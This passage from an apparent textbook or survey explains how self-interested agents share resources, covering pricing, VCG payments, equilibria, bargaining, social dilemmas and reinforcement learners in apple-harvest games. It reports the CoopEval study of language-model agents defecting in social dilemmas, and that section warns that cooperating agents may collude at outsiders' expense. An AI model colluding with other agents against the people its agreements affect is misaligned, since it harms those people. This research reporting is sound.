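The price rises while demand exceeds capacity and falls while capacity is left over, but never goes below zero. The step size η controls how much the price changes each time. With η = 0.9, the price of a charging point goes from 0 to 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7. At 2.7 the third driver drops out and the price stops changing. With η = 4, the price jumps from 0 to 4, but only one driver wants a point at that price, so it falls back to 0 and keeps alternating between the two forever. One method that de Nijs describes avoids this oscillation by adjusting the step size to an estimate of how far the current plan is from the best one.

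### When prices give an exact answer

At a price of 2.5, the three drivers gain 2.5, 0.5 and 0 after paying, for a total of 3, and the payments for the two points add 5. No other way of sharing the points can be worth more than 3 + 5 = 8, because no driver can gain more at that price and there are only two points to pay for. The chosen plan is worth 5 + 3 = 8, so it is optimal. The same argument works whenever the agents' chosen plans stay within every limit and fully use every resource with a price above zero.

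Sometimes no price achieves this. Suppose a workshop has two machines. One job needs one machine and is worth 3, and another needs both and is worth 5. The best plan is to do only the second job. But at any price below 2.5 per machine, both owners want to go ahead, and together the jobs need three machines. Between 2.5 and 3, only the first job goes ahead, for a total of 3.

At a price of exactly 2.5, the owner of the second job does not mind whether it runs. If the owner decides by tossing a coin, the two jobs use two machines and are worth 5.5 on average. This is the best possible result if the limit only has to hold on average. For limits of this kind, the method always has an exact solution, although the agents may have to randomise between plans. But half the time, both jobs run and there is one machine too few.

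Agents can also meet a limit on average but exceed it at times even when none of them chooses at random, because they don't know in advance what they will need. Suppose each of 100 homes has a heat pump that runs half the time, independently of the others, and the local grid can carry 50 pumps at once. Average use is 50 pumps, but the grid is overloaded about 46% of the time.

De Nijs adds a safety margin by planning for a lower limit,

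C* = C − √( ½ · ln(1/α) · Σ mᵢ² )

where mᵢ is the most that agent i can use at once and α is the acceptable risk of exceeding the true limit. For the heat pumps and a risk of 5%, the margin is about 12, so the planner would aim for an average of 38. The formula works for any pattern of independent use, so it is often too cautious. Here an average of 42 would be low enough. De Nijs therefore simulates the resulting plans many times and raises the lower limit step by step until the simulated risk reaches α.

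A planner that can't accept any risk can reserve enough for each agent's worst case, but then much of the capacity may go unused.

### Tolls

On Pigou's two roads, charging drivers on the town road a toll equal to the delay each causes others restores the best split, because travel time plus toll is then the same on both roads when half the drivers use each. The toll has the same effect as a caring weight of 1, but it also works on drivers who care only about their own time and money.

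However, the toll alone does not make any driver better off. Drivers on the town road now travel for 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30, and the rest still travel for an hour. The average trip is 15 minutes shorter, but whoever collects the toll gets the whole gain. If the collector divides the money equally among all drivers, each ends up better off by the equivalent of 15 minutes.

### Why agents may misreport

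A road authority can count cars much more easily than it can check how much a delay matters to a driver. If a planner asks agents how badly they need a free resource, they have a reason to exaggerate. If the planner sets a price based on their answers, they can have a reason to understate their need. Suppose the price of a charging point is halfway between the second- and third-highest reported values, which is 2.5 if everyone is honest. The driver who values a charge at 3 could report 2.1 and still get a point, but pay only 2.05. De Nijs expects that any practical system for sharing resources will have to deal with this problem.

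The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, removes the reason to lie. The planner picks the plan with the best reported total and charges each agent

the others' best total without this agent − the others' total in the chosen plan

An agent's payment equals the value that the others lose because it is present. Without the first driver, the other two would get charges worth 3 + 2 = 5, but they now get only 3, so the first driver pays 2. The second driver also pays 2, and the third pays nothing.

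After paying, an agent has its own value plus the others' total value in the chosen plan, minus the best total the others could achieve if the agent were absent. The agent can't influence the amount subtracted, because the planner calculates it without the agent's report. The first two amounts add up to the group's total, which the planner tries to maximise. The agent therefore does best by giving the planner accurate information, whatever the others report.

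### Three agents and their payments

We can check this with the three agents who share two places on a bridge, now with waiting costs of 1, 4 and 2 per time unit. The total cost is lowest, at 2, when agent 1 waits two units. It would be 4 if agent 3 waited instead, and 8 if agent 2 did. Splitting the wait between agents 1 and 3 would lengthen it to three units in total and cost at least 4, and any split that includes agent 2 would cost at least 5.

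If any one of the agents were absent, the other two could use the bridge without waiting. Agents 2 and 3 each pay 2 because agent 1 has to wait only when both are present. Agent 1 pays nothing because the other two don't wait.

| Agent | Waiting cost | Payment | Total if honest | Lie that changes the schedule | Total after that lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Reports more than 2 per unit | 4 |
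| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Reports less than 1 per unit | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Reports less than 1 per unit | 4 |

If agent 1 claims a high waiting cost, agent 3 has to wait, and agent 1 pays 4, the cost of that wait to agent 3. If agent 2 or agent 3 claims a very low waiting cost, it pays nothing but has to wait two units, at a true cost of 8 for agent 2 or 4 for agent 3. Any smaller lie changes neither the schedule nor the liar's payment, so no agent gains by lying.

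Agent 1 gets no compensation for waiting, even though the planner collects 4. If the planner paid agent 1 its reported waiting cost, agent 1 could claim 1.9 per unit, still wait, and receive 3.8 for a loss of 2. Compensation keeps agent 1 honest only if the amount does not depend on agent 1's report.

### Bidding with a planning problem

So far, each agent has known what the resource is worth to it. A delivery firm may not know what a forklift is worth until it has planned its deliveries, and it can't plan them until it knows whether it will have a forklift. It could work out a plan for every combination of tools, but 10 tools already make 1,024 combinations.

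*Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2011) describes an auction in which each agent submits its planning problem as its bid. The auctioneer chooses the allocation and each agent's plan in a single calculation and charges VCG payments.

In their example, two delivery agents share two trucks, a forklift and a mechanic. An agent with only a truck can deliver furniture, which is worth 50. An agent that also has the forklift can deliver appliances too, which raises the total to 95.3 for the first agent or 112.4 for the second. The auctioneer gives each agent a truck and gives the second the forklift, for a combined value of 162.4. Without the second agent, the first would have earned 95.3 instead of 50, so under the VCG formula the second pays the difference, 45.3. The first pays nothing. The second agent keeps 67.1 after paying, which is more than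 the 50 it would have earned with only a truck.

Problems with 25 agents and 10 types of resource took an average of about 30 minutes on a desktop computer of the time. The method solved another problem in under a minute, although a standard auction might have required the agents to value up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Run times were longest when resources were moderately scarce, and short when there was almost nothing to share or enough for everyone.

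The auction takes place once, before anyone acts, and assumes that agents affect each other only through the tools they hold. *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Wu and Durfee, 2014) lets agents swap tools partway through a mission, but those agents are cooperative and need no payments.

Submitting a planning problem also reveals a firm's business to the auctioneer. Dolgov and Durfee show that agents can disguise the numbers so that the auctioneer can still solve the problem but can't work out their rewards or the probabilities they face. The auctioneer still learns which tools each agent needs.

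### Paying agents to take part in a plan

An agent can also benefit others by being present, in which case it receives a payment instead of making one. *Cost-Optimal Planning by Self-Interested Agents*, a paper by Nissim and Brafman in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Distributed and Multi-Agent Planning* (Nissim, Kovacs and Brafman, 2013), applies VCG payments to tasks that need several contractors, such as building a house.

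In one example, three carriers can each move one package at a time, and two packages have to reach another town. The first carrier can deliver package 1 for 3, and the second can deliver package 2 for 3, so the cheapest plan costs 6. If either of them were unavailable, the third would have to step in, and the total would be 8. The first carrier is therefore paid 5, which is 8 minus the second carrier's cost of 3, and makes a profit of 2. The second is also paid 5, and the third gets nothing.

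The customer pays 10 for work that costs 6. If a carrier were irreplaceable, its payment under the formula would be infinite. Nissim and Brafman therefore recommend the method when several contractors have similar costs, or when the best plan is worth far more than the overpayment.

To calculate the payments, the planner has to solve the problem once with all the agents and then once more for each agent, with that agent left out. Nissim and Brafman tested this on 13 standard planning problems with two to four agents. They also tested a version in which the agents search for the plan together and keep their internal operations private. These are four of the problems, with times in seconds.

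| Problem | Agents | Best plan only | Plan and payments | Plan and payments, with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite 7 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 11 |
| Rovers 12 | 4 | 1.0 | 17 | 67 |
| Transport 4 | 2 | 40 | 52 | 712 |
| Zenotravel 10 | 3 | 57 | 375 | not solved |

In seven of the 13 problems, the payments increased the run time by less than half. Privacy usually increased it more, partly because agents that know less about each other make worse estimates of how far they are from the goal. The unsolved problem exceeded the limit of 30 minutes or 4 GB of memory.

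### Paths for robots and drones

Finding the best paths for many robots is often too slow, so planners usually use a good solution that may not be the best. VCG payments make honesty the best strategy only because the planner maximises the total reported value. If the planner might miss the best plan, an agent might do better by lying in a way that steers the search.

In *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024) solve this by fixing the set of plans the planner considers, so that no report can change it, and requiring the planner to choose the best plan in that set. If the set for the shared bridge contains only the schedules in which agent 2 or agent 3 waits two units, the planner makes agent 3 wait, for a loss of 4. Agent 2 pays 4 because agent 3 would not have waited under the other schedule. No agent can gain by lying, but the group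 loses 4 instead of 2.

Friedrich and colleagues designed three mechanisms for settings such as drone traffic, where operators report how much an arrival is worth to them and how much each time step costs them. The first uses conflict-based search, which finds the best plan but becomes very slow with many agents. The second considers every way of settling conflicts by giving one agent priority over another. The third draws a fixed number of random priority orders, plans paths for each order and picks the best result. Drawing more orders takes longer but may produce a better plan.

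The last two mechanisms also avoid replanning with each agent removed in turn. To calculate an agent's payment, the planner picks the plan that is best for the other agents from those it has already found, with the agent's path still in place.

In tests with dozens to hundreds of agents, these mechanisms were much faster than optimal planning and produced better outcomes than a simple truthful baseline. But Friedrich and colleagues cite a forecast that parcel deliveries in cities alone could require tens of thousands of simultaneous drone flights.

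Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, object that mechanisms like these can leave some agents far better off than others. Their planner considers only plans in which no two agents' outcomes differ by more than a set amount. It then requires both max-min and proportional fairness, and picks the remaining plan with the highest total. There may be no such plan, because the two fairness rules can require different plans, as they did for the drummer and the students. If one flight is worth 100 and another 10, the planner might also have to waste much of the first operator's time to bring their outcomes close together. The planner has to search all the conflict-free plans, which limits how many agents it can handle. Anand and colleagues also propose a truthful mechanism for self-interested agents.

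### Collusion, budgets and urgent needs

VCG payments protect against an agent that lies alone, but not against agents that collude. At the bridge, agents 2 and 3 could each pay 1.5 to agent 1 to report a waiting cost of zero. The schedule would stay the same, with agent 1 still waiting, but agents 2 and 3 would owe the planner nothing, so each would save 0.5. Agent 1 would gain 1 instead of losing 2, and only the planner would lose money.

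Collusion can also give the resource to the wrong agents. Suppose one large firm needs both of two servers and values the pair at 5, while two small firms need one server each and value it at 1. If both small firms claim a value of 6, each gets a server. Neither pays anything, because when the planner removes one of them from the calculation, the other's claim of 6 is still higher than the large firm's 5. The servers produce a value of 2 instead of 5. A single firm could do the same by bidding under two names, which is easy for software agents if new accounts are free. Nissim and Brafman explicitly assume that agents neither collude nor pretend to be several agents.

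The mechanism also assumes that agents can afford their payments. Suppose agent 2 loses 4 for every unit it waits but has only 1 to spend. It can't pay the 2 it would owe for going first, so it has to report a low loss from waiting and wait. It then loses 8, although agent 1 would have lost only 2 by waiting. A bid reflects both how much an agent needs something and how much money it has, so an underfunded ambulance service may bid less for a clear road than a wealthy commuter.

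One response is to reserve a fixed amount of capacity for urgent users so that they don't have to bid in the auction. Someone must then check that their needs are real, or everyone will claim to be urgent. Another response is to give all agents the same number of credits to bid with instead of money. But if leftover credits are worthless, agents have no reason to save them, and the argument for honest bidding no longer holds.

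All of these schemes also need an authority that can collect payments and enforce the plan. In Nissim and Brafman's private version, this is a trusted bank, which can withhold payment if the agents do not carry out the plan. Without such an authority, agents need contracts that each of them has a reason to keep.

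## Agreements that self-interested agents will keep

VCG payments need an authority to collect them. Without one, self-interested agents can still agree to leave room for one another if their plans form a Nash equilibrium, which nobody has to enforce.

### Revising plans in turn

*Scaling Up Multiagent Planning* (Jonsson and Rovatsos, 2011) describes a way to find an equilibrium. The agents start from any set of plans that works. One agent then switches to its best response, the plan that is best for it while the others keep theirs. The agents take turns doing this until none can do better by changing only its own plan. Because only one agent plans at a time, ordinary single-agent planning software can compute each new plan.

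Suppose four drivers choose between a ring road that always takes 50 minutes and a town road that takes 15 minutes times the number of drivers on it. If all four start on the town road, each needs 60 minutes. The first driver to reconsider moves to the ring road and saves 10 minutes. The other three now need 45 minutes each, so none of them wants to move.

In general, each revision changes the other agents' costs, so the agents might keep revising forever. Jonsson and Rovatsos use a known result to show that this cannot happen in a congestion game, where the cost of a resource depends only on how many agents use it. If n agents use a resource, and each then pays c(n), we can calculate

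c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n)

for that resource and add up the results for all resources. This total is called the potential. An agent that leaves a resource with n users lowers the potential by c(n), which is what it was paying. An agent that joins a resource raises the potential by what it will now pay. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the agent's own cost. In the example, it falls from 15 + 30 + 45 + 60 = 150 to 15 + 30 + 45 + 50 = 140, and the driver who moved saved 10 minutes. Since every revision lowers the potential, the same set of plans can never come up twice, and the agents eventually run out of revisions.

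The potential differs from the group's total cost, so the result may not be the best one for the group. The drivers' total travel time falls from 240 minutes to 185, but it would fall to 160 if a second driver took the ring road. That driver's trip would take 5 minutes longer, so a self-interested driver stays on the town road.

Jonsson and Rovatsos tested the method on simulated computer networks, where each agent sent a packet between two random points and costs rose exponentially once a link exceeded its capacity. With 200 agents and 100 nodes, the agents reached an equilibrium after about six rounds of revisions, which took about an hour, and their total cost fell from 1,997 to 1,124. The benefit was greatest where congestion was worst, because each agent had made its initial plan as if it were alone. With 100 agents, the total cost fell by 26% on networks of 100 nodes and by more than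 99% on networks of 10 nodes.

In many planning problems, one agent's actions can also make another's plan impossible. Suppose agent 1 switches on a network link that agent 2 uses later. When agent 1 revises its plan, the method lets it consider only plans that leave agent 2's plan workable, so it must still switch on the link. This limit is like those described earlier, and an agent that cared only about its own packet would have no reason to respect it.

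The method is not guaranteed to settle in such problems, but in tests on three standard types it settled within three rounds whenever the planning software could solve the individual problems. In one delivery task with four agents, it shortened the joint plan from 12 steps to 6 by letting the agents work at the same time. Their costs stayed the same because the initial plan already had the lowest possible cost.

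### Waiting or choosing another plan

Jordán and Onaindia (2015), in *Game-Theoretic Approach for Non-Cooperative Planning*, study agents that each have a few ready-made plans. When two plans clash, an agent can wait or choose a different plan. Each plan is worth 10 for every goal it achieves, minus 1 for every action and a penalty for every step of delay.

For each pair of plans, the program works out who would wait if both agents looked ahead and acted in their own interest. The agents then choose their plans knowing these results. In one problem, agents A and B each have a short plan and a long plan that achieve the same two goals, and other plans that achieve only one goal. The table shows some of the payoffs, with A's first, when each step of delay reduces an agent's payoff by 1.

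| | B's short plan | B's long plan | B's one-goal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's short plan | Cannot both run | 15, 14 | 17, 9 |
| A's long plan | 14, 15 | 14, 14 | 16, 9 |

In equilibrium, one agent uses its short plan and the other uses its long plan. Each would prefer to use its short plan, but if both do, neither can finish.

Jordán and Onaindia then raised the cost of each step of delay to 3.5.

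| | B's short plan | B's long plan | B's one-goal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's short plan | Cannot both run | 7.5, 9 | 14.5, 9 |
| A's long plan | 9, 7.5 | 9, 9 | 16, 9 |

They report that the only equilibrium is now for both agents to use their long plans, which gives each of them 9. But by their own figures, B also gets 9 from its one-goal plan, and A then gets 16 because it never has to wait. Neither agent could gain by changing its plan alone, so this is an equilibrium too. B has no self-interested reason to prefer it, but even a tiny caring weight would make B choose it, leaving A better off by 7.

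The program has to compare every combination of plans, so it suits only small sets of short plans. When either agent could resolve a clash by waiting, the agent that the program considers first usually avoids the wait. Jordán and Onaindia therefore choose the order at random.

### Bargaining over a joint plan

Agents that can negotiate have more options. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example in which two blocks occupy two slots, and each of two agents wants to move one block into the other block's slot. An agent working alone would need four operations, because it would have to move the other block out of the way first. If the agents pick up both blocks at the same time and then put them down in their new slots, each agent needs only two.

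Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider only agreements that leave no agent worse off than having no agreement, and where no change would help one agent without harming the other. When several agreements qualify, the researchers favour the one with the highest product of the agents' gains. If two agents divide a gain of 10, an even split gives a product of 25, while a split of 7 and 3 gives 21. This rule is similar to the proportional fairness that gave the drummer 4 hours, but it applies to what agents gain from the agreement.

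The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that this is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions for a fair bargain. One condition is that the result should not depend on the units agents use to measure their outcomes. Doubling all of one agent's gains doubles every product, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Caring weights, by contrast, depend on a common unit.

Whether an agent gains from an agreement also depends on what we compare it with. At the shared bridge, somebody has to wait, so no schedule leaves every agent as well off as it would be alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore define an agent's gain as the highest cost it would accept to reach its goal, minus its cost under the agreement. In one example, the joint plan has one role that costs 6 and another that costs 2. Agent A would accept a cost of up to 3 and agent B a cost of up to 6, so they would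 accept 9 in total for a plan that costs 8, which leaves a gain of 1 to share. They toss a weighted coin that gives A the easier role seven times out of eight, so each gains 0.5 on average. B usually gets the harder role because it would accept a higher cost, which gives both agents a reason to understate what they would accept.

Agents can even cooperate when their goals conflict. Suppose each of two agents wants to move the same block to a different place, but both also want to swap two other blocks. Success is worth 12 to each. The swap costs an agent 8 if it works alone, and moving the block costs 2. If they toss a coin at the start and the winner does everything, each gains 1 on average. If they first do the swap together, which costs them 2 each, and then toss a coin to decide who moves the block, the average gain is

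½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3

(Zlotkin and Rosenschein give 4 for this example, but their own formula, which also counts the loser's share of the swap, gives 3.)

Bargaining helps agents find a good agreement but does not give them a reason to keep it. After the coin toss, the loser may want to back out. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that designers build agents to keep their public commitments, and that someone can enforce those commitments if necessary.

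### Coalitions and shared journeys

When more than two agents bargain, some of them may prefer to make an agreement without the rest. Suppose two people can share a taxi for 20, and a third would pay 20 for a separate one. If the first taxi makes a detour to pick up the third person, it costs 36, which saves the group 4. If all three split the fare equally, each pays 12, and the first two would rather share their own taxi for 10 each. If the third person pays 18 and the others pay 9 each, nobody has a reason to leave.

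Jordán and Onaindia describe Brafman and colleagues' coalition-planning games as ones in which agents have their own goals and costs and cooperate only if this increases their own net benefit. The framework for finding stable plans covers cases where each agent has one goal and the agents' dependencies do not form a cycle. Jonsson and Rovatsos point out that this approach, unlike theirs, assumes that agents can enforce agreements.

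Hrnčíř and Rovatsos (2013), in *Applying Strategic Multiagent Planning to Real-World Travel Sharing Problems*, use a formal description based partly on these games to plan shared journeys by train and coach in the United Kingdom. To find the journeys, however, they use best-response planning. When n people share part of a journey, each of them pays

(0.2 + 0.8/n) × the cost of travelling that part alone

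Each person's cost is therefore 60% of the solo cost in a group of two and 47% in a group of three. Hrnčíř and Rovatsos made up this discount to resemble a group ticket, and they used travel time as the cost because their data did not include fares.

The full timetable has 240,590 connections, which was too many for the planners, so the program starts with a simplified network of 8,688 connections that ignores departure times. It finds a route for each traveller, lets the travellers revise their routes in turn, and then looks for real trains and coaches that fit the result.

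Hrnčíř and Rovatsos ran 1,400 simulations with 2 to 14 travellers. Each member of a group of three could save up to 53%. On trains in central England, the program found a timetable for 70% of groups of three, but for fewer than half of groups of five or more and almost no groups of eight. Only about 15% of groups of three or four got a timetable that lengthened their journeys by less than 30%.

The travellers agreed to their routes before the program accounted for waiting times. Someone who faces a long wait at a station might prefer to travel alone, so a plan that is stable on the simplified network may not be stable in practice. The proof of convergence to an equilibrium also requires the cheapest route at each planning turn, which the planner did not guarantee.

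### The prisoner's dilemma

Revising plans in turn does not help in a social dilemma, because it leads to the outcome in which nobody cooperates. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two boats share a bay, and each can cooperate by holding back or defect by fishing as much as it can. A boat that holds back loses 1, but the other boat gains 2. The table shows what a boat gets.

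| | Other boat cooperates | Other boat defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Each boat gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other boat does. Two self-interested boats therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

**Repetition** can change this. Suppose that after each season there is a probability δ that the boats will meet again. Both follow a rule called grim trigger, which means that they cooperate until one of them defects and then defect forever. A boat that defects gets 3 instead of 2 this season, but 1 instead of 2 in every later season. It gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later season, and the expected number of later seasons is

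δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

Defecting does not pay if this is at least 1, which is true when δ is at least 1/2.

For the agreement to hold, the boats must not know which season will be their last. If they did, both would defect in that season because they would have no future cooperation to lose. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the season before it, and so on back to the first season.

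**Reputation** extends this to boats that meet a new partner each season and can see what that partner did before. If every later partner defects against a known defector, the calculation is the same and δ again has to be at least 1/2. If only half of the later partners know, a boat that keeps defecting gets 1 from those who know and 3 from the rest, for an average of 2. This is as much as an honest boat gets in later seasons, and the defector also keeps the extra 1 from its first defection, so reputation no longer deters it. A boat that punishes a known defector by defecting may also look like a defector itself, unless later partners know whom it was dealing with.

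**A mediator** is a third party that a boat can ask to choose for it. The mediator announces that it will cooperate for both boats if both ask, and defect for a boat that asks alone. If the other boat has asked the mediator, a boat gets 2 by asking too and 1 by defecting. If the other boat has not, asking has the same result as defecting. Asking is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better, even if the boats will never meet again.

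**A contract** can require a boat that defects against a cooperating boat to pay it an amount p.

| | Other boat cooperates | Other boat defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | p |
| Defect | 3 − p | 1 |

If the other boat cooperates, cooperating is better when 2 is more than 3 − p, which means p is more than 1. If the other boat defects, cooperating is also better when p is more than 1. So with any payment above 1, each boat cooperates whatever it expects the other to do, and neither has to pay. If the contract only takes effect when both boats sign it, each has a reason to sign, because it then gets 2 instead of 1.

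### Language models in the same dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested all four mechanisms on language-model agents. They used six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model had to maximise its own points.

The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In the first of these three, two sellers can undercut each other's prices. In the second, three players decide whether to contribute to a common fund. In the third, an investor has to trust a business partner to share the returns. Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

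For repetition and reputation, the probability of another round was 0.8, and the models were shown what had happened in the previous three rounds. One version of reputation showed only the partner's own past games, while the other also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the models then voted on which one to use.

The table shows average scores across the four games. A score of 0 means the models did as well as if everyone had defected, and 1 means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated.

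| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own games only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, including the models that did not use reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, but only about 20% of the time when it could contribute to a common fund. The models had instructions to maximise their own points, so defecting was the right answer. The result does not show how they would behave if a user asked them to consider others.

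Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can support full cooperation among rational players, and that repetition and the fuller version of reputation can do so if another round is likely enough. A probability of 0.8 was high enough in these games. The differences between mechanisms therefore seem to come from how the models handled each one.

Changing partners lowered the score the most, from 0.59 with a fixed partner to 0.32 or less with new ones. With reputation, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, so a good record brought little reward. Giving the models more information about earlier partners made the results worse. In extra tests on the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated more under reputation when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

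Mediators did worse than contracts in the equal mix mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator, even when using it was in their own interest. But contracts led to unequal payoffs, because they can move points from one player to another. The version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", averaged only 0.56.

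To see what would happen if users switched to the models that earned the most, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which successful models became more common. Without a mechanism, this selection removed the more cooperative models and lowered every model's score. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it removed the models that played badly, and almost all the remaining models cooperated. The simulation only changed how common the six models were, so it did not test whether someone could build a new agent that exploits the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

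### Observation, enforcement and choice

Agents can only respond to a defection if they notice it. Suppose a boat notices the other's defection with probability q. Defecting once still gains 1, but the loss of 1 in each later season now follows only with probability q. Cooperation therefore holds if q·δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means that

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

If boats notice one defection in four, δ has to be at least 0.8 instead of 0.5. In a real fishery, a poor catch may be due to a rival's defection or a cold winter, so boats can also punish each other by mistake. Under grim trigger, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Under tit for tat, a gentler rule, each boat copies the other's last move. This allows cooperation to resume, but two boats that both follow the rule can also take turns punishing each other.

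With repetition and reputation, the agents enforce agreements themselves by refusing to cooperate with defectors. A mediator has to control the actions of the agents that use it, and a contract needs someone who can establish what happened and collect the payment. Both may be easier to arrange for programs on one server than for boats at sea, since the server's operator can see and control what each program uses. Contracts also need something the agents can transfer, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that an item may be worth less to the agent that receives it than to the one that gives it up.

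Even when these conditions hold, agents may all defect, because that is still an equilibrium under any of the four mechanisms. A boat gains nothing by asking for a mediator or signing a contract if the other boat refuses to take part. In *CoopEval*, the vote helped the models settle on one proposal, and in most settings at least one proposal had everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues expected that the models would have had trouble choosing the same proposal if all the proposals had been in effect at once.

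In the first table of Jordán and Onaindia's problem, A and B could also settle the choice by tossing a coin for the right to use the short plan. The loser would keep to the result without enforcement, because its long plan is then the best it can do. This differs from the toss over the block, where the loser gains nothing by accepting the result.

An agreement can also leave out people it affects. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents may cooperate at everyone else's expense, as colluding firms do. Someone who comes to a shared shed after an agent has left for good cannot reward the agent for returning the hammer or punish it for keeping the hammer.

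## Learning to share a renewable resource by reinforcement learning

Most agents discussed so far know in advance how the resource works and what each plan would bring. Agents that use reinforcement learning, like a fishing crew in new waters, know neither and have to learn by trying. They start with more or less random actions. When several agents learn side by side, each agent's results also depend on what the others have learned. A quiet fishing spot, for example, fills up when other crews find it too. An independent learner ignores this and treats the other agents as part of its environment.

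### Two games about apples

Researchers often study this problem with two simple video games in which agents collect apples worth 1 point each. In the harvest game, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. The table gives the regrowth rule from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017).

| Apples within two squares of an empty place | Chance of a new apple per step |
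|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

Once agents have picked an area bare, nothing grows there until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam that takes another agent out of the game for 25 steps. Firing it does not directly change anyone's score.

In the clean-up game, waste builds up in a river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow in an orchard some distance away. Agents can clear the waste, but they earn nothing for it and cannot pick apples while at the river. The river starts too dirty for any apples to grow, so somebody has to clean it before anyone can score. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) points out that every agent faces the same temptation in the harvest game, whereas in the clean-up game only the cleaners make a sacrifice and everyone benefits.

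### Plenty, collapse and exclusion

Perolat and colleagues let a group of self-interested agents learn the harvest game independently. They tracked four measures, because an agent's own score says little about the state of the group. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Equality is

1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N × Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is agent i's total reward and N is the number of agents. It is 1 when all agents score the same, and 1/12 when one of twelve agents gets everything. Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples, so it is low if they strip the map early. Peace is the average number of agents that are in play at any moment.

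For about the first 900 games, the agents were too unskilled to deplete the apples much. They picked apples when they happened to come across them, leaving plenty for the supply to regrow. Efficiency was close to its peak. The agents also learned not to use the beam, since they could detect no benefit from it.

Then the agents became good at harvesting. Each one headed for the densest patches and picked as fast as it could, so the apples were gone about halfway through each game. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when its members acted at random.

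After about 1,500 games, the agents learned that using the beam to take a rival out of play left more apples for themselves. Peace declined as they used the beam more, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often stripped the map of apples before the game ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the sustainable harvest to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint.

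In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to guard a small territory and harvest it sustainably, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map and collected fewer apples each. When all agents had the beam, outcomes were most unequal on maps with walled areas that were easy to guard. On a map where one of these areas was more fertile than the others, the rest never caught up with the agent that first learned to keep rivals out.

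*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured what two agents earn per step in a similar harvest game. An agent holds back by waiting for apples to regrow, and grabs by stunning the other agent and picking everything.

| | Other agent holds back | Other agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Grab | 0.9 | 0.06 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, but the total payoff is higher when one agent shuts out the other (0.89) than when both hold back (0.6). A planner that maximised social welfare would therefore choose exclusion, unless it also gave weight to equality.

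### Why learners take the last apple

Perolat and colleagues found that an agent alone on the map learns to harvest sustainably. We can see why this changes in a group from an area with one apple left and five empty places around it. Each place has a 1% chance per step of growing a new apple, so the first one appears after about 20 steps on average. An agent could leave the old apple, pick the new one and repeat indefinitely. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the future apples have a present value of about 4.9, while taking the last apple is worth 1.

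An agent on its own should therefore wait. But if twelve agents share the future apples equally, each agent's share is worth only 0.4. Each then does better by taking the last apple, even if all the others would have left it, because the agent that takes it keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the loss. In this example, waiting is better for each agent only when there are four or fewer agents.

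The delay also makes the loss hard to learn from. An agent gets a point as soon as it picks an apple, but the apples that fail to grow as a result would have appeared many steps later, after other agents had also passed through the area. The agent therefore has little evidence that its own action caused the loss.

Rewarding every agent for the group's total (a caring weight of 1) would make the loss count in full. But each agent would then also receive rewards for apples that others had picked, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions helped. This problem gets worse as the number of agents increases, according to *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018).

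### Disliking inequality

Hughes and colleagues instead gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes, using a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. At each step, agent i receives

own reward − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

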